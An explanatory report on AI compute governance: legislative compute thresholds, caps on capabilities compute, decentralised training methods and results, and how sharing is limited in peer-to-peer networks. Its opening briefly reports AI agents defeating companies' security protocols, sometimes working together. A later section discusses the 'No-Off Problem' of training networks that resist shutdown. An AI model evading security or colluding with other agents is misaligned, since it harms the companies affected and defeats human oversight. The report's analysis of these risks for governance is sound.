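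California had other reasons to revisit SB 53, its AI safety law. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) mentions AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols, sometimes by working together. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack by OpenAI's agents that summer.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

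On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. Independent evaluators would check developers' models, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting.

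The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so on this view the bill would protect Anthropic from competitors.

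In October, Anthropic publicly defended the bill mainly against the opposite complaint, that it was too weak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino defended the draft's risk thresholds as copied from Californian law and agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. But those thresholds are levels of harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage, so this part of his reply did not answer Sacks.

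McCandlish's figure comes closer to an answer. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set near 10²⁷ FLOP to exempt start-ups would also exempt most of the models it was meant to cover. Sacks's and McCandlish's accounts of the frontier are hard to reconcile unless only a few of the largest models reach 10²⁷ FLOP or the two are counting different things. Published compute totals would show which explanation is right.

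Sacks's worry about start-ups applies mostly to the future, as his word "eventually" implies. At the 2024 cloud price, a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $50 million, which few start-ups could spend on one model. As compute gets cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford such a run, and by then a model of that size will be further from the frontier. Sacks is probably right that a permanent threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover ordinary companies.

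Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would be a clumsy remedy, because start-ups differ from Anthropic far more in money than in FLOP. California's revenue test for its heavier duties separates them more directly. Later versions of SB 1047 similarly added a training cost of $100 million to the compute threshold, so the effective threshold could rise as compute got cheaper. Under a revenue test, however, a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heavier duties.

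### Limiting how a company divides its compute

Some researchers would rather limit how much of a company's total compute goes into making AI more capable. They call this pacing, which means delaying when developers reach a given level of ability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only large training runs would work badly, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms and the unused improvements would pile up. Once the government allowed the runs, progress could come in a sudden burst, and rivals might already have stolen the improvements.

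*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a limit could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code or model involved. Staff and AI tools would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The "capabilities" category includes training stronger models, producing data for them, and running experiments on algorithms. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work, so a company couldn't exempt a project by pointing to its safety benefits.

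The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and development and 19% in serving customers. Pacing would cut the capabilities share to 19% and raise the customer share to 51%, leaving more for safety research and monitoring misuse. The company would keep its chips and could earn more from them. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year.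 They say this delay is probably too short to prevent disaster on its own, and they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

A company under such a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. Of the loopholes they list, Dean and Larsen worry most about external compute and misclassified work. A company could have capabilities work done on machines outside its own records, such as rented or borrowed ones, so shared computing directly threatens the scheme. Or it could label capabilities work as something else, which is easy to do without lying outright because the category has many unclear cases. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could hide work from the executives.

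A company could also get around the cap through customer traffic. Lifland points out that a model sold to the public could do AI research whose results return to the company, and that a company could use a competitor's public model for the same purpose. An auditor would record both uses as ordinary service to customers.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown under this kind of pressure. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, but no company has tested that estimate against a determined attempt to cheat. If the 6% means percentage points of a company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Even 21% would be a large cut from 64%, so the scheme seems better suited to enforcing a large reduction than a precise limit.

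A government could slow development without dividing up compute by making companies wait some months before using a new model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. Caps slow progress immediately, while delays have more effect in the long run.

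Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. A limit on perplexity would apply to the result of training, so better algorithms would not weaken it as they weaken a compute threshold. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture progress made after the main training run. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

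On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the proportion of compute that companies may use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. California's legislators will take it up in 2027. Congress could make parts of it unenforceable by passing a federal discussion draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

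## How does training on scattered computers work, and how far has it scaled?

A rule on compute is easiest to enforce while a large training run needs one large building. Ordinary training needs one because the chips exchange updates after every step to keep all copies of the model identical. In low-communication training, the chips exchange updates less often and the copies differ in between. Developers have used it to train models with tens of billions of parameters over the internet, though with about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs.

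### DiLoCo, step by step

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Each node receives a full copy of the current model and its own share of the training data.
2. The node trains its copy alone for H steps, adjusting the weights after each batch of text.
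3. It works out how far each weight has moved since the start of the cycle.
4. The nodes send each other these differences and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, and each node starts the next cycle from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 on one node and 0.80 on another. The differences of 0.10 and 0.20 average 0.15, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.85. DiLoCo usually moves the weight a little further because it uses momentum, which adds part of the change from earlier cycles. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that removing momentum raised the final loss considerably, from 2.76 to 2.87.

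H determines how often the nodes communicate. In the main 2023 experiment, eight nodes trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps, communicating 500 times less than in ordinary training. They reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. However, the model was hundreds of times smaller than one with 70 billion parameters. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%.

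### Sending pieces, and not waiting

In the original DiLoCo, every node sends an update for the whole model at once and then waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads this traffic out by sending the update in pieces. With two pieces, each exchanged every 100 steps (H = 100), the nodes exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. They keep training while a piece is in transit and send each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

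Together, these changes cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips could stay busy 95% of the time with a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, instead of about 300 gigabits per second. The actual training runs used only two nodes and models of up to 4 billion parameters.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires the nodes to keep pace with each other, so one broken machine can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement. A central synchroniser collects pieces from whichever nodes are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text. A node that fails misses some rounds and catches up later.

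*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so that some chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight nodes, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips. The company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88% with 27%, the result for ordinary training that cannot drop failed chips. The 58% is the fairer comparison. In actual training runs of models with up to 9 billion parameters, quality was about the same as with ordinary training.

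Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. Connections that fast are common between data centres but are dozens of times faster than a home upload. The central synchroniser also suits a company that owns all the sites better than a network of strangers.

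### What compression does to the bandwidth

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, an update for a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 gigabytes. A node sending it at 100 megabits per second would take 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours, which is far too long for training in 20-minute cycles.

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, sends only the largest changes. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, picks the largest changes in each block and rounds them to 2 bits. The node saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next cycle's difference, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets through. Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on a model with 512 million parameters and eight nodes:

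| Method | Share of changes sent | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

Sending 3% of the changes barely reduced quality and cut the total size of one node's updates from about 2.5 terabytes to 2.8 gigabytes. Sending less than 1% reduced quality noticeably.

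*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a model of about this size over the internet, and reports compressing the updates more than 146 times relative to 32-bit numbers. The system sends 64 changes from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, or 896 bits in total. Sending the full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per weight, about 146 times as much. At 16 bits per weight, the ratio is only about 73.

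| Update for 72 billion parameters | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 32 bits per weight | 288 GB | 6.4 hours |
| Uncompressed, 16 bits per weight | 144 GB | 3.2 hours |
| Compressed with SparseLoCo | About 2 GB | About 160 seconds |

Dividing the 16-bit size by 146 would give about 80 seconds, half the actual upload time. Either way, compression cuts the upload from hours to minutes.

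### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, and its participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. When the company Covenant AI announced the model in March 2026, its training run was the largest of its kind.

Up to 20 nodes contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Each node trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. At that pace, the roughly 6,200 rounds would have taken three months. In the INTELLECT-1 run, which trained a model a seventh of the size, the chips spent about 82% of the time computing.

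The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes about 145 seconds and downloading the updates of 19 other nodes takes about ten minutes, so the chips would have been computing only about 60% of the time. The numbers fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. If so, the run needed connections closer to those between data centres than to an ordinary office line.

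Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with others on standard tests. K2 and Llama-2-70B were trained in conventional data centres. The compute figures in this table are calculated with the 6ND formula, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
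| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B, trained with a little over half the compute of Llama-2-70B, beat it on two of the paper's seven tests and lost on the other five. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of training on selected data, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised the score from 62.5 to 67.1.

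Llama 2 is also a weak standard for 2026, because Meta released it in 2023 and training data has improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might now find old-fashioned. The run is good evidence that training over the internet works at this size, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce the model's quality.

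### Checking work from strangers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B without approval, whereas INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved participants. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, but few people could afford the hardware. Covenant's paper gives the requirement as eight B200s. Cruz, who leads a rival project, estimates in *Orion-100B* that these rent for about $50 an hour, which comes to roughly $110,000 for three months.

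An open run needs a defence against people who send useless updates, or who copy someone else's work to collect a reward. Covenant used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss on a small sample of text goes down. Testing everyone this way would take a lot of computation, so the validator tests some participants each round and keeps a running ranking. It also makes quick checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

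Each participant has to train on an assigned portion of the data. If an update improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant probably didn't do the assigned work and gets a negative score. The system also scales each accepted update relative to the median size, so nobody can take over the model by sending enormous updates. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round, and the validator accepted about 17.

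Participants earn rewards for useful work through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. The prospect of payment kept spare participants waiting, ready to quickly replace any that left. But parts of the run were still centralized. The nodes exchanged updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, the validator chose which updates counted, and the training text came in prepared files.

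### Larger models on smaller machines

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every node holds the whole model. In their paper on Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and the running averages that training requires. That comes to about 870 gigabytes for Covenant-72B, but a single A100, an older data-centre chip, has only 80. A person with one chip can't take part in such a run, however fast their connection is.

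The alternative is to split the model itself. Each node holds a few of its layers, processes the text and passes the intermediate results to the next node, and the corrections travel back along the chain. The nodes depend on each other within every training step, so they can't work alone for 500 steps, and developers have to shrink the intermediate results instead. Epoch AI explains that larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that nodes exchange but quadruples the computation.

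Orion-100B, a project of the company Macrocosmos, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, each on a single A100. The run trained three copies of the model, using 48 chips in five American data centres. Cruz reports that compression cut the data passing between stages from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes at a time, and that the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side. The nodes also spent about 18% of the time synchronising the copies.

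Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run was far smaller. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, which is 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the formula, about 700 times less than Covenant-72B. Strangers could not join the run. Cruz calls it a test of whether the system works. It showed that single chips can jointly hold a model of this size, but it did not produce a useful model.

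Cruz also calls Covenant-72B the largest training run over the open internet, but the company 0G lists a 107-billion-parameter system, DiLoCoX, from 2025. Parameter counts are a poor way to compare training runs. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an ambition to train a trillion-parameter model, held by the part of Bittensor that trained Covenant-72B. If all trillion parameters were active and the model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, and finding enough chips would be hard.

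The company Pluralis has come closest to training on ordinary people's machines. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because a machine can work on its own attempt at a problem without waiting for the others, and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model it built from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used about four times as much compute as those updating the weights. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues note that it is unclear whether scattered training was the cause.

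### What the copies lose by drifting apart

While the nodes train alone, each copy of the model adapts to its own data, and averaging several good copies can give a slightly worse model than training a single copy on all the data. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in quality. They trained models of many sizes with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 30 steps, and compared the final loss with that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

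| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Using more copies of the model makes the result worse, but this effect is smaller for larger models. With two copies, the biggest models did slightly better than under ordinary training. These results are more encouraging for linking a few large data centres than for building a network of thousands of small contributors.

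Making up for a 1.1% rise in loss takes about 25% more compute, according to the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, with eight copies needing 1.5 times as much compute as one. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as a centralised one. That is a long extrapolation from eight copies, and a sensible developer would group machines to keep the number of copies down.

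Exchanging updates less often doesn't solve the bandwidth problem on its own either. Charles and colleagues simulated a 405-billion-parameter model and calculated the connection speed needed to keep the chips busy half the time. Ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second with exchanges every 100 steps, and 0.7 with exchanges every 300. Even 0.7 gigabits per second is more than ten times a typical home upload speed, so home users would also need to compress their updates, which adds error.

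### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year. Frontier training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031, if both trends held.

Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs (6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³), so it doesn't show that this growth is continuing. But the gap to some leading models may be smaller than a thousandfold. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as McCandlish said, Covenant-72B used at least about a two-hundredth of their compute, though Anthropic gets much more out of each FLOP.

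Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to stop decentralised training soon and that finding enough chips will be harder. A network with Folding@home's peak speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, if its machines were suitable for AI training. That is about 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and roughly as much as a frontier training run used a few years ago.

Paying people could attract more machines than asking for volunteers. In Epoch AI's comparison, Bitcoin's mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a network that attracted this much money could reach the frontier. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares electricity use instead. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times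 the power draw of 350,000 H100s. This overstates the potential scale, because mining machines are cheap for the power they use and can't train models.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow another 30 to 3,000 times but won't catch up with the frontier this decade. Large companies have little reason to train over the public internet when they can build more efficient data centres. Kryś and colleagues observe that these companies can also adopt any useful method the smaller projects invent.

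### Linking sites that are too small alone

The largest distributed runs will probably come from companies and governments that link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a run using 10 gigawatts across several sites. Training its example model, with 4 trillion active parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens, would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The sites would be large and have a known owner, so this kind of training does little to hide who is running it.

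*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), examines whether distributed training could help Europe build frontier models. Many European computing clusters are too small to train such models alone. Utilities are also more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one that needs gigawatts, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Spreading the sites also makes political agreement easier, because more countries benefit.

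However, distributed training doesn't create chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, while the United States had 1.4 million. By 2030, they expect about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States. Their American figure for 2026 is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. The two estimates presumably measure different things, so the ratio between the regions is more useful than the totals.

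If Europe used all 123,000 for a single 100-day run at 40% of peak speed, it would get about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough to train a very large model, but every other user would have to stop work for three months. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend preparations such as mapping spare electricity and fibre capacity, approving candidate sites in advance, and clarifying how data protection rules apply to training across borders. A rule that treated every link between data centres as an attempt at evasion would hinder this work.

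### Privacy, power and the missing off switch

Supporters of decentralised training hope it will allow models to learn from private data. A hospital or car maker may refuse to give its records to an AI company but be willing to train on them itself and share only the resulting model update. Kryś and colleagues think this could give decentralised projects an advantage over conventional ones and help countries cooperate without moving data across borders.

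Covenant-72B didn't test this idea, since its participants trained mostly on public web text. Its defence against cheating would also be hard to use with private data. The validator has to test each update on some of the text that the participant was supposed to train on, so a hospital would have to share some of its records. A hospital that could do that would have little need for the arrangement. An update can also reveal something about the data used to produce it, so keeping the records on site doesn't fully protect them.

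The other main hope is that decentralised training will spread power. Long, who works for Pluralis, worries that a few companies could shape what whole populations believe, for instance through AI tutors. In Long's proposal, people would own a share of a model in proportion to the compute they contributed. The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for hidden flaws. The weights would stay divided among participants so that nobody could copy the whole model and remove its safeguards.

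This would give more people a say than a single company does, although those with the most chips would still have the most influence. It depends on things that didn't exist when Long wrote, such as an efficient and reliable way to prove that a participant has done the work.

Long acknowledges the main danger, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online. If the model earns them money, they have a reason to stay, and others have a reason to replace anyone who leaves. A persuasive model could even persuade people to contribute more machines.

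Outsiders might stop a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad updates, but this is less likely to work as the network gets better at rejecting them. If it failed, the last resort would be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Long considers the difficulty of stopping a run the greatest long-term risk of decentralised training, yet argues that openness and shared control would reduce the overall danger. That conclusion seems too confident, because openness helps people notice a problem without giving them a way to stop it.

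Nobody has yet built a large training network that is impossible to switch off. Training Covenant-72B depended on a validator and a commercial storage service, and either could have been shut down. Kryś and colleagues add that even a published model needs a lot of specialised compute to run at scale, usually in data centres that officials can find. A true peer-to-peer network for running models would remove that point of control. Covenant AI has released the model's weights under an open licence, so it can't recall the copies. The same would be true if it had trained the model in one building.

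## Where in a peer-to-peer network can sharing be limited?

A limit on sharing works only if the people it restricts don't control whatever enforces it. In a network of independent machines, the enforcer can be the user's own program, the other members, a coordinator, a rule that every member checks, the internet provider, or a court that acts against the operator. Some of these can limit how much people share or who takes part, but very few can limit what the shared machines are used for.

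Most of the evidence comes from networks for science, file sharing and digital money. Some of these had a central server, which makes it easier to see what changes when a network has none.

### The user's own program

Most volunteer science projects use a program called BOINC. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices. A computer's owner can cap the memory, disk space and network traffic that BOINC uses, restrict it to certain hours, or stop it whenever someone is using the computer. The owner can also limit processor time, which BOINC enforces by switching the work on and off. At a setting of 60%, for example, a job might run for three seconds and pause for two.

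Another setting pauses BOINC when the owner's other programs use more than a set share of processor time. The default is 25%, according to *Suspending Computation* (Mod.Sense, 2010), a forum post by a volunteer moderator.

These settings burden honest users very little, and they protect the computer's owner from the project. But the owner can change them at any time, so no one else can rely on them to limit what the owner shares. A government could not use them, for example, to ensure that home computers contribute at most two hours a day.

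Even the owner's control depends on the project's software. BOINC sends a running job an instruction to pause, and the job has to check for it and act on it. Pickett (2022), in *Milkyway running while in use despite preferences*, described two astronomy jobs that kept running while the owner was using the computer. Charlie Fenton replied on the same mailing list that the astronomy program had probably ignored the instruction or been slow to respond.

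BOINC also lets owners refuse jobs for a particular field of science or country. The server then sends them no jobs with that label. But the project writes the labels, so this works only if the project labels its jobs honestly.

The project can also change its program after people join. In the early years of SETI@home, which searches radio signals for signs of alien life, volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the move to BOINC in 2005 made these updates automatic. Automatic updates are convenient, but volunteers approve a project once and never see most of what it later runs.

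### The other members

BitTorrent is a method for distributing large files. It cuts a file into pieces, and people who are downloading the file also upload the pieces they already have to each other. To discourage people from taking without giving, Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes a reciprocal rule:

1. Each program uploads to a few other members at a time, by default four.
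2. It measures how fast each member has been sending data in return, averaged over about 20 seconds.
3. Every ten seconds, it gives its upload slots to the fastest senders.
4. It keeps one slot for trials, and every 30 seconds offers it to a different member, whatever that member has sent.

Suppose Ana can upload 400 kilobytes per second, or 100 through each of her four slots, including the trial slot. The speeds below show how fast the others upload to her, in kilobytes per second.

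| Member | Speed at first | Ana's decision | Speed 30 seconds later | Ana's new decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 90 | Slot | 90 | Slot |
| Chen | 70 | Slot | 70 | Slot |
| Dee | 40 | Slot | 40 | No slot |
| Eli | 0 | Trial slot | 60 | Slot |
| Femi | 0 | No slot | 0 | Trial slot |

Eli's program detects that Ana is sending it data and starts sending some back, so Eli takes Dee's place. Femi never sends anything and will lose the trial slot after 30 seconds, but can still download slowly by using one trial slot after another. If Femi connects to 40 members like Ana, and each rotates its trial slot among 40 candidates, Femi will hold about one slot at any moment, a quarter of what someone with four would get.

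The rule limits how much people can download relative to how much they upload. As a result, honest users with slow connections get slow downloads, and newcomers have to wait for a trial slot before they have anything to trade. The rule doesn't limit what people use the network for, since it works the same way for a pirated film and a free operating system.

Cohen notes that the rule is not part of the protocol, the common language BitTorrent programs use to communicate. A member can therefore run a program with a different strategy, and the others will still exchange data with it. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues showed that every member gives away some capacity without getting anything in return. They built an altered program, BitTyrant, to take advantage of this.

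*BitTorrent is an Auction* offers an explanation. Members in effect bid for a slot with their upload speed, and a winner gains nothing by bidding more than necessary. Eli sent Ana 60 kilobytes per second but needed only to beat Dee's 40. An altered program could have sent 41 and used the other 19 to bid for a slot elsewhere. But Eli can't just take a slot, because Ana's program controls who gets her capacity.

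### A coordinator

Each BOINC project has a server that creates the jobs and hands them out. The people who run the server can turn away a research group before any volunteer's computer works for it, so they can limit what the computing power is used for as well as how much is used.

They can also set quotas. When several groups share a project, each has a balance that grows at a fixed rate up to a maximum and falls as the group uses the machines. The group with the highest balance goes first, so a group that has waited a month can get a small batch done quickly, while one that submits work constantly has to wait.

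Volunteers can alter the software they run and send false results to the coordinator. Some projects publish their code and let volunteers build their own versions, and SETI@home adopted many of its volunteers' improvements this way. Because the server can't assume that a computer ran the official program, it has to check the results.

BOINC's basic check sends the same job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, a third computer does the job. This at least halves the network's useful capacity, and the burden falls on honest volunteers. To reduce it, BOINC records each computer's results and checks reliable computers less often. If the server duplicated only one job in 20, the extra work would fall from 100% to 5%.

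Volunteers can't make the coordinator accept them or give them a bigger quota by altering their software. But a research group that the coordinator refuses can start its own project, because BOINC's server software is open source. The group would have to recruit volunteers, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the software.

### A rule that every member checks

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep and check without a coordinator. In Bitcoin, the best-known example, whoever adds the next batch of payments to the record earns a fixed number of new coins, which has been 3.125 since April 2024. If a member altered their copy of the program to claim ten coins, the other members' programs would reject the whole batch, so the ten coins would be worthless.

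This makes a shared rule very effective against one person with altered software, but much less effective against a large group. In August 2017, some Bitcoin users who wanted a higher limit on batch size switched to software that allowed it. This created a second currency, Bitcoin Cash, with its own network and rule. The old limit still applied to everyone who stayed with Bitcoin.

Honest users all have to repeat the same checks, which is practical when each check takes little computation. BitTorrent also uses a check of this kind. Whoever publishes a file also publishes a short fingerprint of each piece, and members' programs discard any piece that doesn't match.

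Checking AI training takes far more computing, because the surest way to confirm an update is to repeat the work that produced it. If 20 nodes each repeated the work of the other 19, the network would do 20 times as much computing to produce the same model. Checking only a sample of the updates takes less computing but lets some bad work through.

A shared rule is also limited to blocking what a program can measure. Bitcoin's software can check that a payment comes from the owner of the coins, but not what the payment is for.

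### The internet provider

An internet provider can limit its customers' traffic without relying on their software to enforce the limit. In 2007 Comcast, then the second-largest provider in the United States, limited BitTorrent traffic this way. Its equipment inspected traffic to recognise file-sharing programs, then sent each of the two connected computers a forged "reset" message that seemed to come from the other. A reset normally means that something has gone wrong, so both programs closed the connection.

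A customer named Robb Topolski noticed the unexpected resets while trying to share files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then recorded the traffic at both ends of test connections. Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007) report that each computer received resets that the other had no record of sending, so something in between must have forged them. They ran the same test with other providers and found the interference only on incoming connections to Comcast customers.

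Comcast first denied blocking anything, then said it interfered only at times of heavy traffic, and finally admitted that it did so at any hour. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, set out the evidence in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008). Comcast admitted to interrupting about 10% of file-sharing uploads, but independent tests suggested the figure was between 40% and 75% in some communities.

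Many of the people affected were doing nothing wrong. The FCC describes customers who had trouble updating a computer game, downloading open-source software and sharing early wax-cylinder recordings. Eckersley and colleagues found credible reports that Comcast had also disrupted Lotus Notes, an office program. Customers who moved huge amounts of data with a program that Comcast didn't target were unaffected. In one test, sharing a 500-kilobyte file set off the resets even though the connection had been idle for a day. The FCC concluded that the method was poorly suited to its supposed aim of relieving congestion.

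In August 2008 the FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its interference with peer-to-peer traffic and stop it by the end of the year. Comcast pointed out that it was not fined and had set itself the same deadline four months earlier. It complied but challenged the order in court, and a federal appeals court threw it out in April 2010. Judge Tatel (2010), in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the FCC had not shown that Congress gave it power over how Comcast managed its network. The court did not decide whether the interference was acceptable.

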